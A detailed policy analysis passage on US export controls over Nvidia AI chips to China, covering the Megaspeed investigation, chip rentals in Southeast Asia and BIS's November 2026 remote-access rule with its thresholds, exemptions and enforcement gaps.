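Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026) reports that Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, argued that giving up the Chinese market would be "a disservice to our country". The strategic version of this argument depends on software. Developers who write programs for Nvidia's chips find it hard to switch, and every sale Nvidia makes is one Huawei loses. If China can buy good but older American chips, its companies have less reason to help Huawei fix its weaknesses, and American developers still have better chips.

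Chinese officials seem to have accepted this reasoning, and they limited imports to avoid dependence, which is why the policy has worked poorly. A seller can create dependence only if the buyer's government allows it. Small quotas reserved for training give China some of the benefit of American chips without exposing its chipmakers to full competition. Supporters could answer that even 10,000 chips keep a company's engineers working with Nvidia's software, which is true, but those engineers were already using it.

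Opponents argue that the chips make Chinese AI stronger. Mast said at a January hearing that China would probably overtake the United States if it could buy Nvidia's chips freely (Nextgov's *Lawmakers worry over new rule that will allow sales of Nvidia's H200* (2026)). In April, he and the chairman of the House Intelligence Committee said after a classified briefing that the controls had strengthened the American lead, but they did not publish the evidence (House Intelligence Committee (2026)).

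The size of the effect depends on how many chips arrive. At 40 percent of their rated speed, 10,000 H200s would take almost ten months to perform 10<sup>26</sup> operations, the threshold BIS used in 2025 for the largest models. Tencent's full 150,000 would take less than three weeks. The deliveries confirmed so far add modestly to a large company's computing power, while the approved total would have been a major addition. Chinese companies could also rent chips abroad for most of 2026, so some of the imports might only have replaced rentals. But the tripling of H200 server prices suggests computing power was still scarce in China, and in a shortage most additional chips add capacity rather than replace it.

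On this evidence, the opponents have the better argument about large sales. The chips are certain to add computing power once they are running, whereas dependence on American chips would take years to develop, and the Chinese government is working to prevent it.

### Checking a promise made in China

BIS said it would "routinely confirm the accuracy of relevant elements" of the certifications by whatever methods it considered appropriate. It can check the chips' specifications and the sales figures in the United States by questioning the laboratory and auditing the exporter, but the evidence of how the chips are eventually used is in China. The rule does not provide for inspections there, and American officials can visit Chinese companies only with the cooperation of China's commerce ministry, which has delayed visits in the past.

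Suppose a Chinese cloud company rents 500 licensed H200s to an engineering firm in Shenzhen that secretly works for a missile institute. As with a front company in the UAE, counting or tracking the chips would not reveal the violation. BIS would need to know who the firm worked for and what it ran on the chips, and even the cloud company might not know. If the cloud company did know, China's data security law would require it to get official approval before giving records stored in the country to foreign law enforcement, and China's intelligence law requires companies to support state intelligence work.

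BIS might still learn of a violation from an informant, an intelligence agency or a carelessly published document, such as a military institute's tender for computing services. That risk may deter cheating, but it does not let BIS verify that the buyer is keeping its promise to exclude prohibited users from the chips. BIS can test that promise before the sale only by judging the buyer's procedures, and afterward it must rely mostly on luck to discover violations.

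BIS could punish a buyer by refusing further licenses or adding it to the Entity List. Refusing licenses is a weak threat when the buyer's own government blocks most imports and Nvidia has stopped shipping. Adding the buyer to the Entity List is a stronger threat because it would also cut a company such as Alibaba off from other American technology. But BIS would first have to find out that the company had broken its promise.

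## Chinese companies renting American chips abroad before November 2026

Until November 2026, a Chinese company that could not get a license to buy advanced American chips could usually rent them in another country without BIS's permission. BIS had said in 2009 and 2014 that running programs on someone else's computer was not an export, and its chip rules depended on who received the hardware, not who used it. Chinese developers rented thousands of chips in Southeast Asia on this basis. Megaspeed of Singapore, the provider that has drawn the most attention, is under criminal investigation in the United States, but the main suspicion is that chips went to China, not that Chinese customers rented them.

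### What was lawful and what was not

The Malaysian data center described earlier, whose customer was a developer in Shanghai, operated legally as long as its owner was not headquartered in China, kept the chips in Malaysia and told the truth when ordering them. The developer could upload its data, train a model and download the weights.

The owner needed a license to reexport servers to China, so shipping some of them to Shanghai without one would have been smuggling, even if the recipient was a hospital.

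A false declaration can be a crime even if no chip reaches China. If a Beijing company secretly controlled the data center and its managers told the server maker that the owner was Malaysian, the lie would conceal that the headquarters test required a license for the sale.

Singapore does not enforce other countries' export controls, but it prosecutes buyers who lie to suppliers. In March 2025, after the police charged three men with fraud over servers sent to Malaysia, a minister said the government did not know whether Malaysia was the final destination (Fortune's *Singapore probes potential fraud in Nvidia AI chip shipments* (2025)). Singapore had charged four people and four companies by July 2026, and it announced charges against a fifth person and two more companies in November (Singapore Police Force's *Fifth Individual and Two Additional Companies Charged* (2026)).

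Press reports often mention renting and smuggling together. Tom's Hardware's *Singapore company allegedly helped China smuggle $2 billion worth of Nvidia AI*, a summary of a New York Times investigation, says Megaspeed allegedly gave Chinese companies access to its processors or re-exported the processors to China. Providing remote access was generally lawful at the time, but re-exporting the processors without a license was a crime.

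### Rentals in Indonesia and Malaysia

In November 2025 the Wall Street Journal described a rental by INF Tech, an AI startup in Shanghai. Indosat, an Indonesian telecommunications company, bought 32 racks of Nvidia's Blackwell chips for about $100 million and made them available to INF Tech at a data center in Jakarta. Each rack holds 72 chips, so INF Tech could use about 2,300.

Indosat bought the racks from Aivres, a Californian server maker with ownership links to Inspur, a Chinese company on the Entity List. The listing restricted sales to Inspur but not Aivres's sales to an Indonesian buyer. Indonesia was outside the country groups to which exports needed a license, and Indosat was not a Chinese company.

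The Journal had reported another case in June 2025. A Chinese company rented about 300 servers in Malaysia, and its engineers flew there with the training data on hard drives. At the usual eight chips per server, the company rented about 2,400 chips.

Neither rental was large by the standards of the leading developers. At 40 percent of their rated speed, INF Tech's chips would take more than 16 months to perform 10<sup>26</sup> operations, the threshold BIS used in 2025 for the largest models. But 2,300 chips are enough for a lot of useful work, such as training smaller models or adapting published ones.

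### Megaspeed's purchases

Megaspeed operated on a much larger scale. It began in 2015 as 7Road International, with roots in a Chinese gaming business, according to AsiaOne's *What we know about Megaspeed, Singapore-based customer of Nvidia* (2026). By the end of 2024 it had seven subsidiaries in five overseas markets (Cheong and Liang, *Alibaba-Megaspeed financing link traced via Singapore, Malaysia units amid Nvidia chip scrutiny*, 2026). Until August 2025 its senior executives included Alice Huang, a Hong Kong resident who had been its chief executive and one of its key controllers. She is not related to Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang.

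Published totals for Megaspeed's business differ widely. The New York Times put its spending on Nvidia processors at about $2 billion. Reuters later reviewed internal records from 2024 and 2025 that listed about $13.3 billion in deals, as reported in The Straits Times' *Megaspeed's US$13b in AI computing deals* (2026). The larger figure is not a total for chip purchases, because it includes deposits, loans, amendments and overlapping transactions. The largest hardware orders in the records, which Megaspeed's Malaysian subsidiary placed with Aivres, come to about $2.5 billion:

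| Order | Price | Approximate number of chips |
|---|---|---|
| 2,362 H100 servers | $578 million | 18,900 |
| 1,088 H100 servers | $265 million | 8,700 |
| 2,248 H200 servers | $547 million | 18,000 |
| 818 H200 servers | $199 million | 6,500 |
| 249 GB300 units, with added components | $940 million | 17,900 |

The last column assumes eight chips per server and 72 per GB300 unit. The records call the GB300 units "computing modules", but their price suggests they are full racks. Megaspeed agreed to pay about $3.2 million for each before the added components, close to what Indosat paid for a full rack.

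If Aivres filled every order, Megaspeed received about 70,000 chips, with the combined TPP of roughly 120,000 H100s. Under the AI Diffusion Rule, BIS would have limited all of Malaysia's ordinary license holders to a combined total equivalent to about 50,000 H100s through 2027. Reuters could not establish which orders Aivres filled or whether anyone obtained the export licenses that some of the deals may have needed.

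### Alibaba as a customer

Apex Enterprise Solutions, a Singapore company that Alibaba owns, appears repeatedly in the records as a customer for computing services. In late 2024 it had monthly agreements worth about $14 million to $16 million each. For March 2025, the records list two refundable deposits under an agreement running to March 2028: $2.12 billion for 615 computing modules and $1.52 billion for 440 Blackwell systems. A later $1.1 billion agreement added 44,820 petaflops of computing capacity, due by the end of February 2026.

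A petaflop is a thousand trillion operations per second. One GB300 rack performs about 180 petaflops in 16-bit arithmetic, and Megaspeed had ordered 249 of them:

249 × 180 = 44,820

The match is exact, so Megaspeed very probably ordered those racks to fill the agreement. Another agreement listed among the Alibaba dealings covers 2,248 computing modules, and one of the Aivres orders includes the same number of H200 servers. These matches are evidence of what Megaspeed planned, but Reuters could not determine who eventually used all the equipment.

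The deposits work out to about $3.4 million per unit, roughly the price of a rack, so Apex may have been advancing most of the cost of the hardware. That would help explain how Megaspeed imported Nvidia equipment worth thousands of times the cash it had, according to Thairath Online's summary of Bloomberg's reporting.

This kind of financing also makes the legal distinction between renting and buying harder to apply. As an Alibaba subsidiary, Apex needed a license to receive the chips itself. The EAR define an end user as the person abroad who "receives and ultimately uses" an item, but here Megaspeed would have received the chips and Alibaba would have used them. A customer that advances the price of particular machines and keeps them for three years is much like an owner. Still, by 2025 BIS had not published a rule that treated a customer with a long lease as the recipient.

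### What the investigators suspect

The US Commerce Department began investigating Megaspeed in 2024 after noticing activity it considered suspicious. In May 2025 it asked Nvidia for records of direct and indirect sales to Megaspeed, and in June Nvidia put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list, according to the US Department of Justice's *Joint Statement from Department of Commerce and Department of Justice* (2026). That month BIS agents visited Megaspeed with Singaporean officials and interviewed Alice Huang. The Justice Department now leads a criminal investigation, but the statement does not accuse Megaspeed of a particular crime.

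Megaspeed's order for 249 GB300 units from the server maker Aivres is dated July 2025, a month after Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed. If Aivres filled the order, Megaspeed still got Nvidia's chips after Nvidia stopped supplying it.

American investigators have looked into whether Megaspeed helped smuggle chips into China and who really owns it. Its ownership matters because sellers needed a license to supply Megaspeed, even in Malaysia, if its ultimate parent was a Chinese company. US officials also noticed that Megaspeed had imported more chips than its disclosed data centers seemed able to hold, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's biggest SEA customer exposes the limits of US AI export controls*.

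Comparing the equipment's power needs with the capacity of the sites is a rough way to check this. The H100 and H200 servers in the table would need about 85 megawatts, including cooling, and the GB300 racks about 55 more. The records include a May 2025 agreement for 96 megawatts with the Malaysian company YTL, a proposed 100-megawatt site due in 2026 and several smaller leases. Once finished, these sites together could have held the equipment. Any servers that arrived earlier had to be somewhere else, such as a warehouse, another company's data center or China. A shortage of power is a reason to look for the chips but does not show where they went.

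Singapore began its own investigation in February 2025. According to the Ministry of Home Affairs' *Singapore's Investigations into Alice Huang (Huang Le) and Megaspeed International Pte Ltd* (2026), companies under investigation had bought servers and exported them through Singapore to Malaysia. The police wanted to know whether the servers had then gone somewhere else, contrary to what the companies had declared.

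In February 2026 the police concluded that they had too little evidence to show that Alice Huang had committed offenses related to the declarations. They gave her a warning for knowingly providing inaccurate information about her role in the company and barred her from returning. They are still investigating Megaspeed and six other people, none of whom has been in Singapore since the investigation began.

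The Ministry of Home Affairs also complained that Supermicro, an American server supplier, had given only limited cooperation, and that American authorities had given Singapore little help despite repeated requests. Tracing a server can require records from the country that sold it and every country it passed through, but in this case two governments investigating the same company did not share everything.

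Megaspeed has denied wrongdoing and said it runs a "legitimate and lawful business". Nvidia denied that Megaspeed had ties to China. Neither denial rules out Chinese customers, and the Reuters records strongly suggest that Megaspeed had one.

### Nvidia's crisis and the Entity List

Jensen Huang resigned as Nvidia's chief executive on November 12, 2026, after admitting a personal relationship with Alice Huang, who had led a large buyer of Nvidia chips that the US government was investigating. Some US authorities suspected her of ties to Chinese intelligence. Reuters could not verify reports that she was a spy, and Beijing rejected them, according to The Straits Times' *US releases details of Megaspeed probe, says investigation began in 2024* (2026).

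After Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang resigned, House Speaker Mike Johnson described a growing consensus for limiting chip exports (Reuters' *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang resigns in blow to AI boom* (2026)). Nvidia's board reinstated Huang on November 23. The board said that senior US officials had provided input and that it was confident his return posed no national security risk (Xinhua's *NVIDIA board reinstates Jensen Huang as president, CEO and board director* (2026)).

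Hours later, the Commerce Department moved to add Megaspeed, Apex and five related companies to the Entity List. Sellers now need a license to send them anything subject to the EAR, and BIS reviews applications with a presumption of denial. BIS cited a "significant risk" that the companies were or would become involved in diversion. Bot Mutiny's *Megaspeed Added to U.S. Entity List by Commerce* (2026) points out that BIS did not say diversion had occurred. BIS needs less evidence for a listing than prosecutors need for a conviction, so the listing does not settle whether Megaspeed smuggled chips.

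Four days after the listing, Bloomberg reported that a Shanghai data center linked to Alice Huang held advanced Nvidia hardware, including a GB300 rack (The Business Times, *Nvidia Blackwell chips turn up at China site tied to Alice Huang*, 2026). Bloomberg traced the rack to the server maker Gigabyte. Shuoyao, the Chinese company that had pledged the rack as security for a $14 million loan, said its ties to Megaspeed were "limited to ordinary commercial cooperation" (Stan, *Nvidia Blackwell chips pledged for $14M loan at Huang-linked site*, 2026).

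This is good evidence that restricted chips reached China, because BIS has not allowed sales of GB300s there. It is weaker evidence against Megaspeed, because the company's largest known orders went to Aivres, not Gigabyte. Investigators would need to match the rack's serial number to one of Megaspeed's shipments to connect it to the company.

### How much computing Chinese companies rented or smuggled

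In a 2025 report for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist estimated that smugglers brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a median estimate of 140,000. Because smugglers hide their sales, the estimate relies on press reports of smuggling and other public evidence. The range is wide because nobody knows what share of the trade this evidence captures.

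For comparison, the research firm SemiAnalysis projected in 2024 that Nvidia would deliver about a million H20s to China that year. The H20 was Nvidia's main lawful product there. It has a TPP of about 2,400, so a million H20s have the arithmetic capacity of about 150,000 H100s. If most of the smuggled chips were H100s or similar, they added almost as much capacity as the H20s under the median estimate, about a fifteenth as much under the low estimate, and at least twice as much under the high estimate.

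The comparison leaves out Huawei's chips and the Nvidia chips that Chinese companies had bought earlier, so smuggled chips were a smaller share of China's total computing power than it shows. It also understates the H20, which has fast memory and runs trained models better than its TPP suggests.

Criminal cases give a more certain minimum if the allegations are true. The US Department of Justice says 17 defendants in six investigations face charges connected with smuggling billions of dollars' worth of semiconductors. At $30,000 each, $2 billion would buy about 67,000 chips. Prosecutors bring charges only when they can identify suspects and gather evidence, so the true number is probably higher.

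There seems to be no equally detailed public estimate for rented computing. It could have been comparable to smuggling in size, since the combined TPP of Megaspeed's orders was close to that of the 140,000 chips in the median smuggling estimate. But the orders covered two years, some may not have been filled, and some of the capacity may not have gone to Chinese customers. Adding these orders to estimates of smuggled chips could also count some hardware twice if any of it later went to China.

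Rented chips also do not appear in an inventory of chips inside China, so counting only domestic data centers underestimates what Alibaba can train. An estimate that added every chip in Southeast Asian data centers with Chinese customers would be too high, because those data centers have other customers too.

For American security, renting has an advantage over smuggling because the hardware stays in a country where the United States may have influence, and the provider can cut a customer off. A smuggled chip can run for years without anyone outside China controlling it. But once a renter has trained a model and downloaded its weights, it keeps the model even if the provider closes its account. BIS justified its 2023 controls largely by what advanced models could do. By that reasoning, renting chips to train models undermined the controls almost as much as buying them.

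### Customer checks by cloud providers

In January 2024 the Commerce Department proposed that American cloud providers verify the identities of their foreign customers. They would have had to collect names, addresses, payment details and similar information, and make sure their foreign resellers did the same. They would also have had to report foreign customers training large AI models that could help with malicious cyber activity.

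The proposal would have given the government information it lacked about who was renting computing power. Providers would not have needed a license to serve Chinese customers, although Commerce could have restricted particular accounts or countries linked to malicious cyber activity. A Chinese company training a commercial model could have identified itself truthfully and continued to rent.

The proposal's larger gap was that it covered only American providers and foreign companies that resold their services. Megaspeed and Indosat ran their own hardware, so the proposal would not have applied to their rentals to Chinese developers. A rule for American clouds alone could also have sent customers to less cooperative foreign providers.

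The requirement to report AI training also rested on President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which President Trump revoked in January 2025. The identity checks rested on an order Trump issued at the end of his first term, so the revocation did not remove their legal basis. There seems to be no record of Commerce finalizing either part.

### The May 2025 guidance

On May 13, 2025, the day it announced the end of the AI Diffusion Rule, BIS issued a policy statement on chips used to train AI models. BIS said exporters might need a license if they knew a foreign data center would use their chips to train a model for a company headquartered in China or another D:5 country, and knew the model would support weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence. A license might also be required if a data center that already had the chips began using them this way, or if a U.S. person helped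 with the training.

BIS was applying existing end-use controls to cloud providers, which made it harder for a chip seller to claim that it had no responsibility for who its customers served. In separate guidance, BIS listed warning signs, including a data center that could not show it had enough power, cooling or space for the chips it ordered. Officials had similar doubts about Megaspeed.

But the requirement applied only if the seller knew about both the Chinese customer and the prohibited use. Alibaba could train a shopping assistant in Malaysia without triggering it, and a startup could do the same with a general-purpose model. Such a model can later help a military, but the seller would rarely know that when it shipped the chips. The guidance therefore didn't restrict most commercial rentals.

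### The Remote Access Security Act

Members of Congress tried to give BIS direct authority over chip rentals. The Remote Access Security Act would amend the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 to let BIS control a foreign person's access to controlled technology over a network, as well as exports of the technology itself.

The House passed a version in September 2024, but it lapsed when that Congress ended. Representative Mike Lawler, a New York Republican, introduced a new version in 2025, and the House passed it by 369 to 22 on January 12, 2026. There is no sign that the Senate had voted on it by late November.

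The bill would have let BIS restrict rentals without tying the rules to a shipment of hardware or to a narrow list of military uses. It would not have banned any rentals by itself, and BIS would still have had to decide which chips, customers and uses to restrict. Foreign providers might also have refused to obey rules on services they sold outside the United States.

### Chinese-owned buyers outside China

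On May 31, 2026, BIS issued guidance confirming that buyers with Chinese parent companies needed a license. This requirement applied to a company such as Apex if it wanted to buy chips for its own data center in Singapore.

BIS also said that, until further notice, the guidance did not require legitimate operators of existing data centers to stop using, storing, servicing or disposing of their chips if their activities complied with the EAR.

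The guidance did not cover rentals, so it gave companies such as Apex another reason to rent. On November 16, 2026, BIS required licenses for supplying large data centers anywhere in the world that serve companies headquartered in China (Stan, 2026, *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*).

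## The November 2026 rule on remote access

BIS released its rule on remote access on November 16, 2026, and it took effect three days later. The rule adds two license requirements. One covers chips for data centers abroad that provide large amounts of computing power to companies from China and other embargoed countries. The other covers advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, unless the recipient is American. BIS issued it as an interim final rule, so companies have to comply while the public is still commenting.

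### Data centers with Chinese customers

Section 744.24, a new part of the EAR, sets the first requirement. A company needs a license to export, reexport or transfer an advanced AI chip if it knows that the chip will go into a data center that provides "a significant volume of computing power" to certain customers. These are companies that are headquartered, or whose ultimate parent is headquartered, in Macau or a D:5 country. BIS reviews applications case by case.

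The rule can apply to a data center in any foreign country. Some press reports got this wrong, including *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026), which said the rule restricts shipments to data centers "in countries under U.S. arms embargoes". Sellers already needed a license to ship advanced chips to those countries. The new requirement matters for data centers elsewhere, such as one in Norway with a large customer in Beijing.

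The BIS requirement covers "direct or indirect access" and computing power provided "to or for" a company. Apex, Alibaba's subsidiary in Singapore, counts as Chinese because of its parent. If a Thai reseller rents chips and passes them on to Apex, Apex has indirect access. A contractor that trains a model for a Beijing company is using the chips for that company, even if nobody in Beijing logs in. But a startup that moved its headquarters from Beijing to Singapore and had no Chinese parent would seem to fall outside the rule if the move was genuine.

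BIS attached the license requirement to the hardware rather than declaring that renting out a chip is an export. When chips ship, the seller has to consider who the data center's customers will be. For chips that are already installed, BIS relies on its definition of an in-country transfer, which includes a change in an item's end use. If a data center in Malaysia begins renting enough chips to a developer in Shanghai, BIS treats the new use as a transfer that needs a license, even though the chips stay where they are. The law firm Wiley concludes in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* that the rule "materially narrows" BIS's position that providing computing power is not an export, but does not entirely overturn it.

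This approach seems to leave out data centers in the United States. Under the EAR, a sale from Nvidia to a data center in Texas is not an export, a reexport or an in-country transfer, which takes place within a foreign country. So a Chinese company could apparently still rent 2,000 chips in Texas without anyone needing a license under section 744.24. The Remote Access Security Act, which the House passed in January, could close that gap. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape*, written before the rule, describes the bill as an attempt to clarify that export law covers some foreign access to computers in the United States.

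The difference in treatment is a change of policy. In the AI Diffusion Rule, BIS said it would restrict renting chips abroad for inference only if it imposed the same restriction at home. The new rule covers inference as well as training, and it seems to apply only abroad.

### How many chips make a significant volume

BIS set the threshold at 12 million aggregate TPP. Using the H100's TPP of about 15,800 and the GB300's of about 60,000, this works out to:

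12,000,000 ÷ 15,800 ≈ 760 H100s

12,000,000 ÷ 60,000 = 200 GB300s

That is 95 servers with eight H100s each, or just under three of Nvidia's 72-chip GB300 racks. As chips improve, customers will be able to rent fewer and fewer of them without a license, unless BIS raises the threshold.

The large rentals of 2024 and 2025 would have been well over the threshold. If INF Tech's 2,300 Blackwell chips in Jakarta were B200s, they total about 83 million TPP, seven times the threshold. The 249 GB300 racks that Megaspeed apparently ordered for Alibaba total almost 1.1 billion TPP, 90 times the threshold.

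A customer just under the limit can still train a much smaller model, adapt a published one or run a chatbot. At 40 percent of their rated speed, 760 H100s perform about 10<sup>25</sup> operations a year, so they would need more than ten years to reach the 10<sup>26</sup> that BIS used in 2025 to identify the largest models. BIS said it wanted to limit computing power that companies could use for "training or running" advanced models. The threshold is low enough to stop a single site from training the largest models for a Chinese customer, but the site could still run some advanced models on a modest scale.

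It is less clear how to count several Chinese customers at the same site. In its introduction to the rule, BIS refers to computing power for "an entity" in one sentence and for "companies" in another. If the limit applied to each customer separately, a data center could rent 700 H100s to each of ten Chinese companies without a license. That would defeat much of the rule's purpose, and the word "aggregate" suggests that BIS meant to add the customers together. Morrison Foerster also uses "companies" when describing the threshold, and a cautious operator would count all of its customers from D:5 countries and Macau as one.

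### Renting compared with buying

BIS said in its press release that the rule brings the protections on remote access closer to those on physical shipments, but the two still differ considerably. The table shows how a Chinese company could obtain H200s under the rules in force in December 2026.

| Method | License | Review |
|---|---|---|
| Import H200s from the United States to China | Required | Case by case, with conditions |
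| Have a subsidiary buy H200s for its own site in Malaysia | Required | Presumption of denial |
| Rent more than about 760 H200s from a Malaysian company | Required for the data center's chips | Case by case |
| Rent fewer than that from a Malaysian company | None under section 744.24 | None |
| Rent H200s in the United States | Apparently none | None |

The gap between the rules for buying and renting is wider for Nvidia's newer chips. If a Chinese company asks to buy GB300s, for a site in China or elsewhere, BIS applies a presumption of denial. If the same company asks to rent them from a Malaysian operator, BIS reviews the request case by case. A reasonable security argument for this difference is that the operator can cut the customer off. The argument is weaker for training than for inference, because the customer keeps any model it has downloaded.

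### Linked data centers

An operator could try to stay under the threshold by spreading a customer's chips over several buildings. To prevent this, BIS adds up the computing power in "linked data centers". Morrison Foerster describes these as facilities networked to share resources, balance workloads and replicate data "as a unified whole". A shared system that moves jobs to whichever site has free chips probably links the sites in this sense, but an ordinary internet connection between them presumably does not.

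A Malaysian company with a data center in Johor shows how the rule works. It bought 2,000 H100s in 2025, when no license was necessary, and rents them to four customers. In 2027 it opens a second site near Kuala Lumpur with 1,000 more H100s and runs the two sites as a single system.

| Customer | H100s in Johor | TPP | H100s at both sites | TPP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer in Shanghai | 600 | 9.5 million | 900 | 14.2 million |
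| Malaysian bank | 500 | 7.9 million | 700 | 11.1 million |
| Japanese carmaker | 500 | 7.9 million | 800 | 12.6 million |
| Australian drug company | 400 | 6.3 million | 600 | 9.5 million |

With only the Johor site, the operator has no obligation under section 744.24, because the Shanghai developer has access to only 9.5 million of the site's 31.6 million TPP. When the second site opens, the developer's access rises to 14.2 million, which is over the limit. The Japanese carmaker's 12.6 million does not count, because Japan is not in Group D:5.

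If the seller of the second batch knows about the developer's plans, it needs a license under section 744.24 before it ships. Read literally, the requirement covers every advanced chip going into the linked data centers, including those for the bank and the carmaker, because it depends on what the data center does, not on which customer will use each chip. One large Chinese customer can therefore affect an operator's supply of chips for everyone else. If the developer asks for the extra 300 chips only after the second site has opened, the operator needs a license for the change in use.

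The operator could avoid section 744.24 by limiting the developer to 759 chips. It could also run the sites separately, in which case the developer would have 9.5 million TPP in Johor and 4.7 million at the second site, both under the limit.

If a shared scheduling system can send the developer's jobs to any of the 3,000 chips, BIS might argue that the developer has access to all 47.4 million TPP, even if the developer never rented more than 600 chips. Morrison Foerster advises operators with several sites to consider keeping the computing power they provide to customers from D:5 countries and Macau separate from the rest.

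The linked-site rule restricts training more effectively than inference. A Chinese company could rent 700 H100s from each of five unrelated providers, 3,500 in total, without any provider exceeding the threshold. It would struggle to train one large model on them because the chips would have to exchange results constantly over long distances, but it could easily run copies of a finished model at all five sites, since each copy can answer users independently.

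### Chips already abroad

The requirement applies to later reexports and in-country transfers as well as to the first sale. According to Morrison Foerster, it applies even if the company holding the chips was not involved in the original purchase. A Malaysian operator that buys used H100s from a local bank has the same duties as one that bought them from Nvidia.

There is also no exemption for foreign products with little American content. This could matter for a data center that a manufacturer builds in a factory and sells as one product. Under section 744.24, a $100 million unit containing $20 million of American chips would not be exempt, even though its American content is below the usual 25 percent threshold, because BIS looks at the chips inside the unit rather than the unit as a whole.

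BIS treats existing services separately. A data center that was already providing more than 12 million TPP to Chinese customers when the rule appeared must obtain a license within 90 days, by February 17, 2027, to continue. The Malaysian data center in the first section, which had a thousand H100s and a large customer in Shanghai, would be over the threshold if that customer used all of them. It could apply for a license or take back about 240 of the chips.

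The operator must have the license by the deadline, not just have applied for it. BIS has not promised to decide within 90 days, so a careful operator would need a plan for reducing the service if no answer came. BIS says a data center that continues without a license will "face future export restrictions". This suggests that BIS would punish such an operator mainly by withholding new chips, a serious threat to a company that needs to replace its hardware every few years.

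The 90 days are for data centers with existing customers. Johnson wrote incorrectly that they were for companies with pending or ongoing chip sales. Chip sellers get 30 days, and only for qualifying shipments that were already on their way.

### The exception for recommendation systems

A Chinese company can rent any amount of computing power abroad for a "commercial recommender system". These systems choose which products to show a shopper or which video to play next. BIS said recommender systems do not pose the same threat to national security as other uses. The exception matters commercially because ByteDance and Alibaba, two of the largest Chinese buyers of AI chips, depend on recommendations for TikTok and online shopping.

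The same chips can also train a language model. If ByteDance rented 2,000 H100s in Singapore for TikTok's recommendations and later moved 1,000 of them to training a chatbot, it would be using 15.8 million TPP for a purpose outside the exception, and the operator would need a license. The operator might not notice the change, because cloud customers usually control their own software and both uses keep the chips busy. To rely on the exception safely, an operator would need a contract that limits what the customer may run and a way to check that the customer complies.

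BIS's reasoning is also open to question. It listed "weaponized disinformation" among the dangers of advanced AI, and a social media company's recommendation system determines how many people see a piece of disinformation. BIS may have judged that blocking these systems would disrupt ordinary business for little benefit, since much smaller systems can also promote propaganda, but it did not make that argument in its summary of the rule.

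### Licenses for five countries

Under the second requirement, sellers now need a license to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, or to transfer them within those countries, even if no Chinese customers are involved. BIS said the five countries present "a higher-than-normal risk of diversion". The Commerce Secretary can add other countries after consulting either the Secretary of State or the president's national security adviser.

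Singapore, Malaysia and Indonesia are unsurprising choices after the Megaspeed investigation and INF Tech's rental in Jakarta. Brazil is harder to explain from the public record, since no major known smuggling or rental case involved it. BIS gave the same general reason for all five countries in its summary.

The license requirement also applies to small orders. A Thai university that wants 16 H100s is far below the threshold in section 744.24, but its supplier now needs a license. The AI Diffusion Rule would have let the university buy up to 1,700 a year without one. However, the new rule does not cap the number of chips a country can receive.

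The rule exempts recipients that have their headquarters in the United States or whose ultimate parent does. Read literally, this covers an American subsidiary of a Japanese company if the subsidiary has its own headquarters in the United States. A subsidiary with a Chinese parent would still need a license under the older headquarters test.

The exemption depends on monthly reports. Stan writes that the American companies must file them, while Morrison Foerster says the exporter, reexporter or transferor must. The second reading is more plausible because the same party would otherwise need the license. On that reading, a Taiwanese server maker that ships to Microsoft's data center in Malaysia would file the report, and Microsoft would file it if it moved its own servers there from Texas.

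Two data centers on the same street in Johor can therefore face different rules. Microsoft can receive 5,000 chips without a license, while the supplier of a Malaysian company next door has to wait for BIS to approve each order. German and Japanese companies are in the same position as the Malaysian one, although the AI Diffusion Rule would have given them privileges close to those of American companies.

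The distinction has some basis in security, because American investigators and courts have more power over Microsoft than over a foreign operator. But it is a crude test, since it does not depend on how well either company guards its site. A careful Japanese operator gets no credit for its precautions before it applies.

The exemption covers only the five-country requirement. If an American cloud company in Singapore provides ByteDance with more than 12 million TPP for training language models, its chips need a license under section 744.24, as any other provider's would.

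### Threats against host governments

BIS also warned countries that "tolerate evasion" of the rule. Commerce would consider several responses:

- restricting imports from the country
- requiring new licenses for advanced chips
- lowering the country's status in the export control system
- adding the people and companies involved to the Entity List, or temporarily barring exports to them

BIS can do most of this under its own powers. Import restrictions would presumably need a different law, such as one that presidents use to impose tariffs. Because Malaysia exports so much to the United States, the threat of import restrictions could be more serious for it than losing some AI chips.

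BIS did not say in its summary what counts as tolerating evasion. The term could cover a government that refuses to investigate a known smuggler, or one that has no law against renting chips to Chinese companies. If BIS treated Singapore's policy of not enforcing other countries' export controls as tolerance, it would be demanding that foreign governments enforce an American rule on services sold within their own borders. A threat to punish only governments that protect smugglers would be easier to defend, but it would do little about rentals that are legal where they take place.

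The rule also tightens checks on chip factories, which must presume that certain advanced chips they make for other companies are controlled AI chips unless they show otherwise. BIS removed some of the ways to overcome that presumption for designers in China and other countries that need licenses for AI chips, to make it harder for these designers to have such chips made abroad.

### Whether suppliers can know the tenants

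Section 744.24 applies to a seller that has "knowledge" of how the data center will use the chips. As elsewhere in the EAR, knowledge includes being aware that a use is highly probable. BIS expects data centers and chip exporters to carry out "robust due diligence" on their customers, including checking whether anyone in Macau or a D:5 country directly or indirectly owns or controls them.

The company that rents out the chips is in the best position to check who the customer is. At $2 an hour per chip, 760 H100s would cost about $13 million a year, and a company normally knows who pays it that much. It signs a contract, collects the money and often helps the customer set up its network. It can ask for ownership records before giving the customer access.

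A chip maker is further from the final customer. Nvidia may sell to a server maker, which sells to a data center, which rents to a reseller, which finds the customer. The chip maker can ask for a list of tenants, but the list may be confidential or incomplete, and it can change the day after delivery. Morrison Foerster notes that the test is what the seller knows at the time of the transaction. If the data center signs a Chinese customer six months later without having planned to, the data center is responsible.

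Some rentals leave evidence much earlier, as Apex's deposits with Megaspeed did. A supplier that asked how a small company could afford billions of dollars' worth of servers might have found the customer before shipping. The new rule gives suppliers a strong reason to ask, because BIS can infer knowledge from a deliberate failure to ask.

Hidden ownership is the harder problem. A Chinese company could set up three firms in Singapore, each renting 500 H100s at the same site. None would exceed the threshold alone, but together they would have about 24 million TPP. The firms would lie on a questionnaire, so the operator could discover their common owner only by tracing ownership or noticing that they shared engineers, bank accounts or software.

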